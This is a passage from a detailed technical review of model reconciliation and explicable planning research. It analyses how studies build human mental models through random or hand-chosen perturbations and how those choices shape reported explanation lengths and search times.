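With the usual definitions of "pick-up" and "put-down", the first pair of states in the Fetch example is identical. The second pair differs by 0.8, because the robot has tucked its arm at location 1 while the person expects it to be at location 2. The third pair differs by about 0.83, and the robot's fourth step counts as 1 because it has no counterpart. The distance is (0 + 0.8 + 0.83 + 1)/4, or about 0.66. Most of this comes from one extra action, which keeps the robot a step behind the expected plan.

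The three distances can disagree about which of two plans is closer to what the person expects. The table compares the two optimal plans in M_R with the three-step plan that the person expects.

| Robot's plan | Action distance | Causal link distance | State sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up, tuck, move, put down | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| tuck, pick up, move, put down | 0.25 | 0 | 0.87 |

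The action distance ignores order, so it is the same for both plans. The causal link distance is smaller for the plan that tucks first, because "tuck" then no longer comes right before "move" and its two links drop out of the count. The state sequence distance is smaller for the plan that picks up the block first, because the robot then begins as the person expects. These formulas cannot determine which plan a person would find more natural.

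Most research on model reconciliation avoids this choice by comparing plans only by cost. The two plans in the table cost the same, so comparing costs cannot distinguish them either. In the book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that this use of cost assumes that the robot knows exactly what costs the person has in mind and that the person cares about nothing else.

### Learning from people's ratings

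Kulkarni and colleagues use people's ratings to decide how much each distance matters. Participants watch or read a plan and mark each action 1 if it makes sense to them and 0 if not. The plan's score is the fraction of its actions marked 1. For each rated plan, the researchers find the expected plan with the smallest combined distance and record the three distances to it. They then fit a regression model that predicts the score from these distances.

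The robot uses these predictions to search for plans. A plan's score can rise or fall as the plan gets longer. For example, a car that turns left and parks is behaving sensibly, but if it then switches on its left indicator, that last action makes no sense and lowers the score. The robot therefore keeps searching after it finds a first plan, looking for plans with better scores, up to a limit on plan cost.

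Only one part of this method is learned directly from the ratings.

| Part of the method | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The robot's model, M_R | written by hand |
| The human's model, M_H | written by hand, with the help of a questionnaire in the driving experiment |
| Matching of action names between the two models, where they differ | written by hand in the driving experiment |
| Expected plans | computed as the optimal plans in M_H |
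| The three distance formulas | taken from earlier research |
| The relation between the distances and people's scores | learned from ratings |

The learned part can make up for some errors in the rest. If people do not expect optimal plans, the method measures distances from the wrong plans, but those distances may still correlate with people's scores. The regression needs only this correlation to make useful predictions.

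### The driving and delivery experiments

The first experiment used a simulated autonomous car that changed lanes, made way for parked emergency vehicles and took turns at four-way stops. Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for 16 problems from the car's own model, M_R. Twenty people with driving licences rated about eight plans each, for a total of 159 ratings. They also answered questions about how such a car should behave, and the modeller used the majority answers to write M_H.

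The second experiment used a real Fetch robot that carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Its cheapest plan was often to carry a device and a drink together, but the drink might spill on the device. The modeller wrote an M_H in which carrying them together cost more, based on what people usually expect of such a robot. Two people rated each plan, giving 40 ratings in total for 13 problems. (The paper gives 20 plans for each problem, but 40 ratings with two for each plan means 20 plans altogether.)

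The best regression method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for the delivery robot. Ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the distances, accounted for only 54% and 31%, so the relation between distance and score was not simple. The random forest's high figures need some caution because Kulkarni and colleagues do not mention calculating them on a separate set of plans, and a random forest can fit a few dozen plans closely without finding a rule that holds for others.

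Tests on new problems are better evidence. In each test, a new group of participants rated the robot's optimal plans and the plans the search had selected for explicability.

| | Driving | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| New problems | 13 | 8 |
| Participants | 10 | 9 |
| Which plans scored higher | explicable plans, on all 13 problems | explicable plans |
| Extra cost of explicable plans | none on 6 problems, some on 7 | some on every problem |

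The six driving problems show that a robot can sometimes become easier to understand without increasing the cost of its plan. This is possible when several plans tie for the lowest cost, since an ordinary planner has no reason to pick the one that makes sense to people. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that can change lanes in three steps and then switch on its indicator, or indicate first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance between them is 0, but only the second looks right to a passenger. The delivery robot always needed a higher-cost plan to make sense to people, because it had to make separate trips for drinks and devices. Plans in which it stacked cups on top of devices received the lowest scores.

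These results are evidence that the method as a whole does better than a robot that ignores what people think. They are much weaker evidence that people expect optimal plans in M_H. Participants judged the plans they saw, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not ask them to write down the plan they had expected, or compare the method with a version that used near-optimal plans in M_H. A driver may object to a late indicator because it breaks a rule of the road, without having planned the whole manoeuvre.

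### The case for a useful approximation

In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not necessarily perfectly rational, but say studies have still found the explanations useful in many situations. They add that one could substitute more realistic expected plans and distances without changing the basic algorithms much. This is plausible for the search, which only needs a test for when to stop. But someone would still have to supply the more realistic test, and they say elsewhere in the book that researchers are far from being able to model people's reasoning limits accurately.

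They cite no study when they make this reply, but later in the chapter they describe two kinds of user study. In one, participants judged a robot's routes with the help of explanations, and in the other, participants wrote explanations themselves. Most participants who judged routes did so correctly and found the explanations useful. This supports the claim about usefulness, at least for routes on a floor map, where people can compare alternatives by eye. It doesn't show that people work out optimal plans for themselves, which would be harder in a task with many interacting actions.

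The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues contains more direct evidence. When a route was already optimal on the participants' own map, they should have had no reason to ask for an explanation, but they asked about a third of the time. When the route was not optimal on their map, they failed to ask about 40% of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the unexpected requests partly to the scoring system, which made participants cautious, and partly to the effort of checking a route. They think the missing requests most likely reflect the limits of people's reasoning. If people accept any route within some margin of the optimum, that could explain some of the missing requests but not the unexpected ones, because an optimal route falls within any margin.

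## How do researchers make the human's model for an experiment?

To test a method for model reconciliation, researchers need pairs of models that differ. They usually start from M_R, which they write themselves or take from an existing planning problem, and make M_H by perturbation, which means deleting, adding or changing items in a copy of M_R. To illustrate an idea, they choose the changes by hand to fit a story. To measure how fast a method runs or how long its explanations are, they need many pairs, so a program usually makes the changes at random.

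### Changes chosen to fit a story

In the Fetch example, the three items that Chakraborti and colleagues left out of M_H all concern the posture the robot needs for driving. Someone who has never thought about posture could easily miss all three, so leaving them out is a believable mistake.

In the search-and-rescue example by Sreedharan and colleagues, the initial state in M_H includes some facts that are not in M_R and omits others that are. All these errors come from the commander's out-of-date blueprint.

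*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) uses similar stories. In one, a person working in a kitchen does not know that there is oil on the floor. The oil covers several squares of the floor plan. The person is wrong about every one, and an assistant meant to prevent an accident has to mention them all. In another, a robot's operator does not know that the robot is wide or that it can only move through wide spaces.

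Researchers also choose differences by hand when they plan to test explanations on people. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) studied explanations that a robot gives piece by piece while it carries out its plan. They introduced participants to a simulated Mars rover but deliberately did not tell them that the rover has limited storage and memory, or that it must calibrate its camera for a target before taking a picture. They then treated these omissions as the difference between M_H and M_R.

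### Random changes to competition problems

For larger tests, researchers mostly use problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The original problem serves as M_R and a changed copy as M_H. Many of these tests include Blocksworld, in which a robot hand builds and takes apart towers of blocks. Its usual version has four actions:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
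|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

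Chakraborti and colleagues set the pattern in 2017. They took four problems each from Blocksworld, Logistics (delivering packages) and Rover (collecting samples and images on another planet). They removed preconditions and effects at random from the general definitions of the actions, so a deletion from "pick up" applies to every block. The two models differed by ten items in Blocksworld and Rover and by five in Logistics. In a further Blocksworld test, they varied the number from three to ten. The initial state, goal and costs stayed the same. It matters whether the random choice covered both add and delete effects, but they do not specify this.

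Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, rewrote both models as logical formulas and used logic solvers to find the smallest explanation. They used the same three domains but made M_H in eight ways:

- remove one random precondition from every action
- remove one random effect from every action
- remove one random precondition and one random effect from every action
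- remove several random preconditions and effects from every action
- remove all preconditions from every action
- remove several random facts from the initial state
- remove all effects from every action
- remove all actions.

Even the mildest of these recipes can produce strange beliefs. "Put down" has only one precondition, that the robot is holding the block, so the first recipe always removes it. In the resulting M_H, the robot can put down a block at the bottom of a tower, and the block then counts as clear.

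Vasileiou and colleagues also tested their method on problems from outside planning, made up of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. They removed between 10% and 40% of the clauses at random, and cut a fifth of the alternatives from the same share of clauses. Removing a whole clause leaves the person with less information, but removing an alternative leaves them with a stronger claim. For example, "the door is locked or the alarm is on" becomes "the door is locked", so the person may be certain of something untrue.

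The following year, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, used 40 problems from ten competition domains. They kept the first three recipes of 2021 and added two with stated amounts:

- remove fifteen random preconditions and effects, on average, from every action
- remove ten random facts, on average, from the initial state.

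The first of these cannot be meant literally for Blocksworld, because none of its actions has more than eight preconditions and effects combined. Fifteen could be removed from the whole domain, since its four actions have 27 in total.

The 2022 article also covers hybrid problems, in which actions take time and quantities such as fuel change continuously. These problems contain processes, which run for as long as their conditions hold, and events, which happen as soon as their conditions hold. For 32 problems from eight such domains, Vasileiou and colleagues used the five recipes again and added three more:

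- change the duration of every action that takes time
- change these durations and also remove five random preconditions and effects, on average
- remove two events and processes, on average.

They do not specify how much the durations changed. The last recipe did not apply to three of the domains, which have no events or processes.

Caglar uses random deletion in two experiments. The first concerns an assistant that watches a person do a task and warns them before they make a mistake. Caglar deletes five preconditions and delete effects at random, makes five versions of M_H for each of four domains, and combines each version with five problems. The second experiment concerns explanations that also reveal the intentions of a robot's designer. Here Caglar removes random preconditions or delete effects to make three versions of M_H for each of five domains. Neither experiment removes add effects.

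Zakershahrak and colleagues also ran tests without participants, on ten problems from Rover and Barman, a domain about mixing drinks. They made M_H by removing items from M_R, but do not report how many they removed or whether they chose them at random.

Sreedharan and Bercher are the exception because they added facts as well as deleting them. They took five problems each from Blocksworld, Rover, Driverlog (drivers and trucks) and Zenotravel (air travel), and made five versions of M_H for each problem by randomly adding or deleting five facts in the initial state. This gave 100 pairs of models, which they have published along with their code.

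The table compares these recipes with the models written for a story.

| Source | What differs | How much | Choice | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, Fetch | preconditions, one add effect | 3 items | by hand | deletions |
| Sreedharan and colleagues, search and rescue | initial facts | a few passages | by hand | both |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, study with people | limits on storage, memory and camera | a few rules | by hand | deletions |
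| Chakraborti and colleagues, tests | preconditions, effects | 3 to 10 items | random | deletions |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, tests | items in M_R | not stated | not stated | deletions |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021 | preconditions, effects, initial facts, whole actions | from one item per action to everything | random, or all of a kind | deletions |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022 | preconditions, effects, initial facts; also durations, events and processes | from one item per action to an average of fifteen | random | deletions, and changed durations |
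| Caglar, assistant | preconditions, delete effects | 5 items | random | deletions |
| Caglar, designer's intentions | preconditions or delete effects | not stated | random | deletions |
| Sreedharan and Bercher | initial facts | 5 facts | random | both |

### What each kind of deletion does to the robot's plan

Two methods of making the human's model can each delete five items and still pose quite different problems, because the effect of a deletion depends on the kind of item. Researchers can work out that effect in advance if no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false and if costs stay the same. Both conditions hold in Blocksworld.

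In the first case, M_H lacks some of M_R's preconditions, delete effects or goal facts but is otherwise identical. Every plan that is valid in M_R is then also valid in M_H. When the same plan runs in both models, it starts from the same state, and each action adds the same facts but may delete fewer in M_H. Each state in M_H therefore contains every fact in the corresponding state in M_R, and perhaps some extra ones. Extra facts cannot block an action or the goal, and M_H requires no facts that M_R doesn't.

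These deletions can only add plans. The robot's plan stays valid and keeps its cost, so it needs an explanation only if M_H also allows a lower-cost plan.

If M_H instead lacks some add effects or initial facts, every fact in an M_H state is also in the corresponding M_R state, so every plan that is valid in M_H is also valid in M_R. The robot's plan is optimal in M_R, so M_H cannot contain a better one. The plan therefore needs explaining only if it is invalid in M_H. Removing a whole action from M_H has the same effect, since it only removes plans that use the action.

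A problem with two blocks shows both cases. Block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is for the robot to hold B, and every action costs 1. The robot's optimal plan is to unstack A from B, put down A, and pick up B. In each row below, M_H is correct except for one deleted item.

| Item missing from M_H | Cheapest plan in M_H | The robot's three-step plan |
|---|---|---|
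| picking up needs an empty hand | 2 steps: unstack A, pick up B | valid, but one step too long |
| picking up needs a clear block | 1 step: pick up B | valid, but two steps too long |
| picking up needs a block on the table | 3 steps | optimal |
| unstacking makes "hand empty" false | 2 steps: unstack A, pick up B | valid, but one step too long |
| the goal fact "holding B" | 0 steps | valid, but three steps too long |
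| unstacking makes the lower block clear | none | not valid |
| putting down places the block on the table | 3 steps | optimal |
| the initial fact "hand empty" | none | not valid |

In the first five rows, the deleted items are preconditions, a delete effect and a goal fact, and the robot's plan is valid in all five. In the last three, they are add effects and an initial fact, and the plan is either optimal or impossible. The two rows where the plan is still optimal show that a random deletion may leave nothing to explain.

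Deleting both preconditions and initial facts from M_H can make the robot's plan look impossible and a shorter plan look possible. Suppose M_H lacks the precondition that the robot can only pick up a clear block, and also the initial fact that A is clear. In this M_H, the robot cannot unstack A, so its plan is impossible, but it can pick up B directly in one step. The explanation needs both corrections. If the person hears only that A is clear, they accept that the plan works but still see a shorter one. If they hear only about the precondition, they think the task is impossible.

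Adding an element to the model has the opposite effect of deleting it. An extra precondition, delete effect or goal fact can only remove valid plans, and an extra add effect or initial fact can only add them. Changing a cost leaves the set of valid plans the same but can change which one is cheapest.

The argument does not apply to the events and processes in hybrid problems, because these happen without the robot choosing them. If M_H lacks one of an event's conditions, the event may happen at a time when it ruins the plan.

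### Plans that look too long and plans that look impossible

How researchers make the human's model therefore partly determines whether an explanation has to show that the robot's plan can be carried out or that it is optimal.

Caglar's recipes produce only the second task, because they remove only preconditions and delete effects. The results of the experiment on designers' intentions fit the derivation. In Depots, a domain about moving crates, the robot's optimal plans have five or ten steps, while the optimal plans in M_H average between 2.3 and 5.3 steps. Simulating an overly optimistic person suits the experiment on warnings, since such a person will try actions that fail. But neither recipe can produce a model of someone who wrongly thinks a task is impossible.

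Vasileiou and colleagues report the opposite tendency in their 2022 article, where the shortest plan in M_H was at least as long as the robot's in almost all of their problems. They called their experiments "strongly biased" towards showing that a plan is valid, and added a test in which M_H contains two to ten shorter plans that do not work in M_R.

The derivation can account for this bias when a recipe deletes initial facts or add effects, but not when it deletes only preconditions. In that case the robot's plan remains valid in M_H, so it needs an explanation only if M_H has a shorter plan. Yet Vasileiou and colleagues report an explanation of at least one item for each of the 40 problems made with this recipe. Either these problems are exceptions to their remark, although they make up a fifth of the 200 in the main test, or the recipe they used differs from the one they describe.

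Readers can't work out the balance for Chakraborti and colleagues' random deletions from the description, because each deletion may remove an add effect or a delete effect, and these shift the balance in opposite directions.

Sreedharan and Bercher both add and delete facts, so their method can produce either problem. The five changes often had a large effect, so the simulated people often expected a plan very different from the robot's. The average gap between the optimal plan lengths in the two models ranged from 5.72 steps in Zenotravel to 10.36 in Blocksworld, while the average length of an optimal plan ranged from 7.4 steps in Zenotravel to 14.6 in Rover.

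### Mistakes that the recipes leave out or make rare

People overlook rules, but they also believe in rules that do not exist, such as that a robot can lift only small blocks. Such a rule is an extra precondition in M_H, and none of the random recipes adds one. The search by Chakraborti and colleagues can both add items to M_H and remove them, but their tests never exercise removal because M_H contains only omissions.

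The method by Zakershahrak and colleagues depends more heavily on deletion. In their definition, an explanation can add items from M_R to M_H but cannot remove any. If a person believed in an invented rule, the robot could not correct it. Their recipe never produces a human model with such a rule, so the problem cannot show up in their tests.

Using only deletions is defensible, because a missing add effect can make the robot's plan look impossible just as an invented precondition can. The two kinds of error may be interchangeable for measuring a search. They are less obviously interchangeable for a person, who has to learn something new to correct a deletion but give up a belief to correct an invented rule.

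None of the random recipes changes the goal. The method by Chakraborti and colleagues allows for errors about the goal, since it counts each goal fact as an item, but their tests contain none. Zakershahrak and colleagues leave differences in the goal and the initial state out of their definitions for simplicity. Yet a person who is mistaken about a robot's goal may find its whole plan puzzling, even if they know exactly how every action works.

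The recipes do not include wrong costs either. Sreedharan and Bercher give every action a cost of 1 in both models, and Vasileiou and colleagues' 2021 paper measures cost by the number of steps. The closest case is the changed durations in the hybrid problems. But a different cost alone can change the expected plan, as it did for the drinks and devices in the delivery experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues.

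Random recipes can produce errors with a common cause, but they rarely do. In the two-block example, A is on B, but a person who has not looked closely might think the blocks are side by side. This one mistake changes three facts in M_H by removing "A on B" and adding "A on table" and "B clear". The problem has nine possible facts, so there are 84 ways to choose three and reverse them. Only this choice gives a possible arrangement of the blocks. The other 83 describe situations that cannot exist, such as a block that is clear although another block is on top of it.

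The odds of giving the person a belief that could be true of real blocks are worse in the smallest Blocksworld problem that Sreedharan and Bercher used. It has 40 actions, which corresponds to four blocks. If no block can be on top of itself, there are 25 possible facts and 53,130 ways to change five of them. Four blocks and a hand can be arranged in only 125 ways, so if every set of five changes is equally likely, fewer than one in 400 produces such a belief.

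Deletions from actions raise a similar problem. Removing one precondition from every action produces a human model that is slightly wrong about everything the robot does. In the hand-written examples, the errors are concentrated in one area. The Fetch user is mistaken about driving but knows how to pick up a block, and Zakershahrak and colleagues gave their participants several gaps in knowledge about the same camera. A random procedure could produce these patterns only by chance.

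### The reasons given for the recipes

None of these researchers supports a random recipe with data on the mistakes people make. The reasons they give are methodological. In the 2022 article, Vasileiou and colleagues say they used five recipes to make their analysis more comprehensive. In the 2021 paper, they assume that M_R is correct and complete and that only M_H contains errors or omissions. They consider this reasonable because the robot explains its plan from its own point of view. That is a reason to treat M_R as the standard, but it doesn't help determine which errors M_H should contain.

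Sreedharan and Bercher have a more technical reason for changing only the initial state. They prove that one can turn any difference between two ordinary planning models into a difference in initial facts. In Blocksworld, for example, one could add a fact that works as a switch and rewrite the rule for picking up a block so that it has to be clear only if the switch is on. The switch is then on in M_R's initial state and off in M_H's. A method that handles differences in the initial state can therefore handle missing preconditions too.

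The proof shows that the method can solve problems with any kind of error, but the test problems are less varied. Sreedharan and Bercher describe changing facts in the initial states of competition problems and do not mention switches, so the simulated people are wrong about the initial situation but not about any action.

The driving experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues comes closest to a data-based procedure for making the human's model. The modeller wrote M_H from the majority answers to a questionnaire, which gave a single model for everyone and left out the minority answers. With the full set of answers, a program could have sampled errors as often as people made them and kept together the errors that tended to occur in the same person.

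## How does the choice of differences affect reported explanation lengths and run times?

Tests of model reconciliation usually report, for each problem, how many corrections the shortest explanation contains and how long an algorithm takes to find it. Both depend on what the researchers deleted or changed when they made M_H. Evaluations from 2017, 2022 and 2026 contain enough detail to trace the effect.

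### Short explanations in the 2017 tests

Chakraborti and colleagues deleted random preconditions and effects from the action definitions and computed several types of explanation for four problems in each of three domains. The table gives the number of items in each explanation.

| Domain | Full model difference | Plan patch | Minimally monotonic (MME) | Minimally complete (MCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
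| Blocksworld | 10 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Rover | 10 | 9 or 10 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

They report that MCEs and MMEs are about 20% as long as the full difference "in certain domains", and take this as a sign that minimal explanations are useful. MCEs average 21% of the full difference over the eight Blocksworld and Rover problems but 90% in Logistics, where the full difference has at most one more item than the MCE. MMEs average about 20% only in Rover, and over 40% in Blocksworld.

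The size of an MCE as a percentage of the model difference depends on how many deletions are irrelevant to the plan. Suppose the Fetch robot can also open doors, and M_H lacks seven preconditions of the door-opening actions. The model difference grows from three items to ten. Carrying the block to location 2 involves no doors, so the MCE is still the single correction that moving needs a tucked arm. The MCE falls from a third of the difference to a tenth, although the robot tells the person the same thing.

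Random deletion produces many such items. In the four Blocksworld problems, the plan patches contain 5, 8, 4 and 7 items, so 16 of the 40 deletions concerned actions that were not in the robot's plan.

In Rover, almost every deletion concerned an action in the plan, so unused actions can't account for the short explanations there. An item can belong to one of the plan's actions and still make no difference, like the precondition that a block must be on the table in the two-block problem. One correction can also make others unnecessary. All three items in the original Fetch difference concern the robot's plan, but correcting one is enough to rule out the shorter plan.

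In Logistics, by contrast, Chakraborti and colleagues found that removing a single item from M_R was enough to stop the plan being optimal in most of these problems. They don't explain why Logistics differs from Rover. The two domains also had different numbers of deletions, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

The number of deletions can also be large relative to the size of the domain. The usual version of Blocksworld has 27 preconditions and effects, so deleting ten removes more than a third of the robot's action model. An explanation with two or three items looks short compared with this difference, but few real users would know so little about some actions while knowing the rest so well.

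### Search times in the 2017 tests

The search for an MCE tests every smaller set of corrections before it reaches one that works. If the models differ by k items and the MCE has m, the number of models it may have to test is

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. With ten differences, this comes to 11 models for an MCE of one item, 56 for two items and 176 for three. The run times follow the same pattern. Without the rule that tries relevant corrections first, the search took 13.5 seconds in the Rover problem with a one-item MCE and between 104 and 111 seconds in the three with two items. In Blocksworld, it took about 35 seconds for two items and 168 to 178 for three.

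The number of differences also matters. In another test, Chakraborti and colleagues varied this number in Blocksworld and recorded how many seconds it took to find an exact MCE.

| Problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

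They describe the growth as exponential and conclude that even a modest number of differences can be a problem. But the growth varies widely from one planning problem to another. Going from three differences to ten multiplied the run time by about 22 in problem 1 and about 376 in problem 2.

Which items are missing may matter even more than how many. In the main test, the search on Blocksworld problem 2 took 126.6 seconds, also with ten differences. If the problem numbers refer to the same problems in both tests, as they seem to, a different set of ten deletions could account for most of the 54-fold increase. Chakraborti and colleagues don't report explanation lengths for the second test, so readers can't check whether its MCEs were longer.

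The benefit of the rule that tries relevant corrections first also depends on the deletions. The rule reduced search time by 29% to 66% in Blocksworld, but by less than 10% in Rover, and made almost no difference in Logistics. This is expected from the plan patches, because hardly any deletions in Rover and Logistics concerned actions outside the robot's plan, so the rule had few corrections to postpone.

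Irrelevant deletions have the opposite effect on the search for an MME, which starts from M_R and looks for items the robot can safely leave out. In Blocksworld, the MMEs had 3, 4, 5 and 5 items, so the robot could leave out 7, 6, 5 and 5. The search expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32 of 1,024 possible models, or exactly 2⁷, 2⁶, 2⁵ and 2⁵, so each deletion that the robot can safely leave out doubles the number of models expanded. The search took 2,018 to 3,801 seconds in Rover, which had the shortest MMEs, and 9 to 14 seconds in Logistics, where it was faster than the MCE search. The same set of deletions can therefore make one kind of explanation look quick to compute and the other slow.

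Chakraborti and colleagues also tested a faster approximation. Instead of computing the best plan in each corrected model, it makes three simpler checks:

- the robot's plan is valid in the corrected model
- the plan costs less than it did in M_H, or the plan that the person expected no longer works
- every action in the robot's plan contributes something that a later action or the goal needs.

A plan can pass all three checks without being optimal. Even so, the approximation found explanations of the same length as the MCE in every Blocksworld and Rover problem, and Chakraborti and colleagues note how close it came to the exact method. In two of the four Logistics problems, however, its explanations had three items while the MCE had five. These shorter explanations must have been incomplete, because the MCE is the shortest complete explanation. The approximation was reliable in the domains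 where random deletion had left little to explain.

### The faster algorithm changes with the recipe

In 2021, Vasileiou and colleagues compared the 2017 search with a logic-based algorithm. The two took similar times on most problems when M_H lacked one precondition or one effect per action. When M_H lacked more, the logic-based algorithm was faster, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more, and the 2017 search ran out of time on all twelve problems in which M_H lacked several preconditions and effects per action. There were exceptions, such as a Blocksworld problem where each action lacked one precondition and one effect, which took the 2017 search 9.5 seconds and the logic-based algorithm 125 seconds.

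The 2022 article by Vasileiou and colleagues has a different logic-based algorithm and more problems, which makes the effect of the recipe easier to see. On one Blocksworld problem, number 8, the order of the two methods reverses:

| Missing from each action in M_H | Items in the explanation | 2017 search | 2022 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one precondition | 3 | 62 seconds | 297 seconds |
| one precondition and one effect | 6 | 869 seconds | 30 seconds |

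The robot's plan and model are the same in both rows, but the older search is nearly five times faster with the first recipe and 29 times slower with the second. A paper that used only one recipe would have reported only one of these results.

The reversal also occurs on other problems. For each recipe, the next table shows how many of the 40 problems each method was faster on, based on the published times. If only the 2022 algorithm produced a result, it counts as faster.

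| Missing from each action in M_H | Average explanation | 2017 search faster | 2022 algorithm faster | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one precondition | 1.6 items | 27 | 11 | 2 |
| one effect | 2.2 items | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| one precondition and one effect | 3.6 items | 13 | 25 | 2 |
| many preconditions and effects | 5.4 items | 3 | 37 | 0 |

The available program for the 2017 search could not handle the fifth recipe, which deletes initial facts.

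Vasileiou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the length of explanations and plans. The 2017 search works through sets of corrections, so it takes longer when the explanation is longer. The 2022 algorithm writes out both models as logical formulas for every step of the plan, so its run time grows with plan length. To test this, they varied the two lengths separately in Blocksworld. For six-step plans, the 2017 search's run time rose from 0.5 seconds with a two-item explanation to 500 seconds with a ten-item one, while the 2022 algorithm's stayed at about one second. With a two-item explanation, lengthening the plan from 6 steps to 26 raised the 2022 algorithm's run time from 1 second to 70, while the 2017 search took no more than a second.

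The kind of deletion also matters, because the 2022 algorithm's first step works better for some errors than others. The algorithm runs the robot's plan in M_R and records which relevant facts are true at each point. It then replaces every formula in M_H that is false under those values with the correct one from M_R. Vasileiou and colleagues describe this as reshaping the person's knowledge so that the plan becomes valid.

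If M_H lacks only preconditions, this step has nothing to replace, because every formula left in M_H is also in M_R and therefore true. On Blocksworld problem 8, the algorithm took 297 seconds with the step and 296.5 without it. When an effect was also missing, the step reduced the time from 101 seconds to 30. The 2022 algorithm therefore benefits from recipes that make the robot's plan look impossible, but not from recipes that model overly optimistic people.

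### The bias towards validity

Vasileiou and colleagues recognised that most of their explanations only had to show that the robot's plan was valid. This seems inconsistent with their first recipe, because the robot's plan should still be valid in an M_H that lacks only preconditions.

Their logical encoding makes it possible to check this. Each precondition occurs in only one kind of formula, which states that if the robot takes a certain action at a certain step, a certain fact is true at that step. Deleting the precondition only removes these formulas. The robot's plan satisfied all the formulas, so it still satisfies the rest. This also holds for preconditions that require a fact to be false.

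The algorithm also returns an empty explanation if the plan is already valid in M_H and no shorter plan exists, but none of the 40 explanations for this recipe is empty. If Vasileiou and colleagues applied the recipe as they describe it, all 40 models must therefore allow a shorter plan than the robot's, and their remark about validity does not fit these problems. Shorter plans might help explain why the 2022 algorithm took longer for three items than for six on Blocksworld problem 8.

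The hybrid problems, in which some quantities change continuously, have a similar discrepancy. Vasileiou and colleagues explained only why plans for these problems were valid, because no planner can guarantee an optimal plan for them in general. Deleting preconditions from actions should then leave nothing to explain. That was true of the four problems in one domain, but the other 28 had explanations of one to three items. Both discrepancies would make sense if the program deleted something besides preconditions, but whether it did is not clear from the article.

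In the extra test that Vasileiou and colleagues ran to correct the bias, the number of items in the explanation equaled the number of false shorter plans in M_H. The table compares the results with those of the earlier Blocksworld test and gives times in seconds. The ranges cover plans of different lengths in the earlier test and four problems in the new one.

| Items in the explanation | 2017 search, earlier test | 2022 algorithm, earlier test | 2017 search, with shorter plans in M_H | 2022 algorithm, with shorter plans in M_H |
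|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5–1 | 1–70 | 2.5–3 | 0.2–3 |
| 4 | 2–8 | 0.9–75 | 50–62 | 1–2.5 |
| 6 | 9–20 | 0.8–73 | 1,225–1,240 | 11–13 |
| 8 | 300–313 | 1–80 | no result | 104–111 |
| 10 | 500–505, no result for the longest plan | 1–85 | no result | 841–850 |

Vasileiou and colleagues highlight the gap between the two methods, which reaches a factor of about 100 at six items. This gap supports their claim that the new algorithm performs better when M_H contains many false shortcuts.

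For an explanation of six items, the 2017 search took at least 60 times as long here, where it had to rule out shorter plans, as it did in the earlier test. The 2022 algorithm had stood out in the earlier test because its run time barely changed with the length of the explanation, but here the time rose from at most 3 seconds to more than 840. Vasileiou and colleagues do not name the domain of the new problems, so a change of domain may account for some of the difference. Still, two explanations of the same length can clearly take very different amounts of work, and a benchmark that consists mostly of validity problems would not show this.

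### Blind search in the 2026 tests

Sreedharan and Bercher compared blind search and the 2021 algorithm by Vasileiou and colleagues with two methods of their own, which translate the task into existing kinds of planning problem. One is the method with a leader and a follower, and the other uses actions with several possible outcomes to go through every shorter plan. Each method had 30 minutes for each of 100 pairs of models, and the two models in a pair differed in five initial facts.

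The translation with uncertain outcomes solved only 18 of the 100. The table gives the results of the other three methods, with the range of average times over the five problems in each domain.

| Domain | Average explanation length | Blind search | Leader and follower | 2021 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2.8–3.6 items | 9–16 s | 2–7 s | 1–3 s |
| Driverlog | 1.4–2.4 items | 3–50 s | 4–19 s | 5–455 s |
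| Rover | 1.0–2.0 items | 2–19 s | 1–30 s | 10–52 s, solved 15 of 25 |
| Zenotravel | 1.4–2.0 items | 5–50 s | 0.2–328 s | 130 s, solved 5 of 25 |

Blind search solved all 100 and was faster on average than the leader-and-follower method on 10 of the 20 original problems. Sreedharan and Bercher call its results surprisingly good and think the explanations were short enough for the search to stop early. They point out that it did worse than both the leader-and-follower method and the 2021 algorithm in Blocksworld, where explanations were longer.

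Using only five differences also limits the search, because they allow just 2⁵ = 32 sets of corrections. Blind search therefore never had to test more than 32 models. With ten differences, the limit would have been 1,024. The experiments did not test how blind search performs when a person is wrong about more than five things.

Some of the problems needed no explanation at all. Sreedharan and Bercher publish only the mean and standard deviation of the explanation lengths for each group of five cases, but sometimes these are enough to work out the individual lengths. The second Rover problem has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The derivation is as follows:

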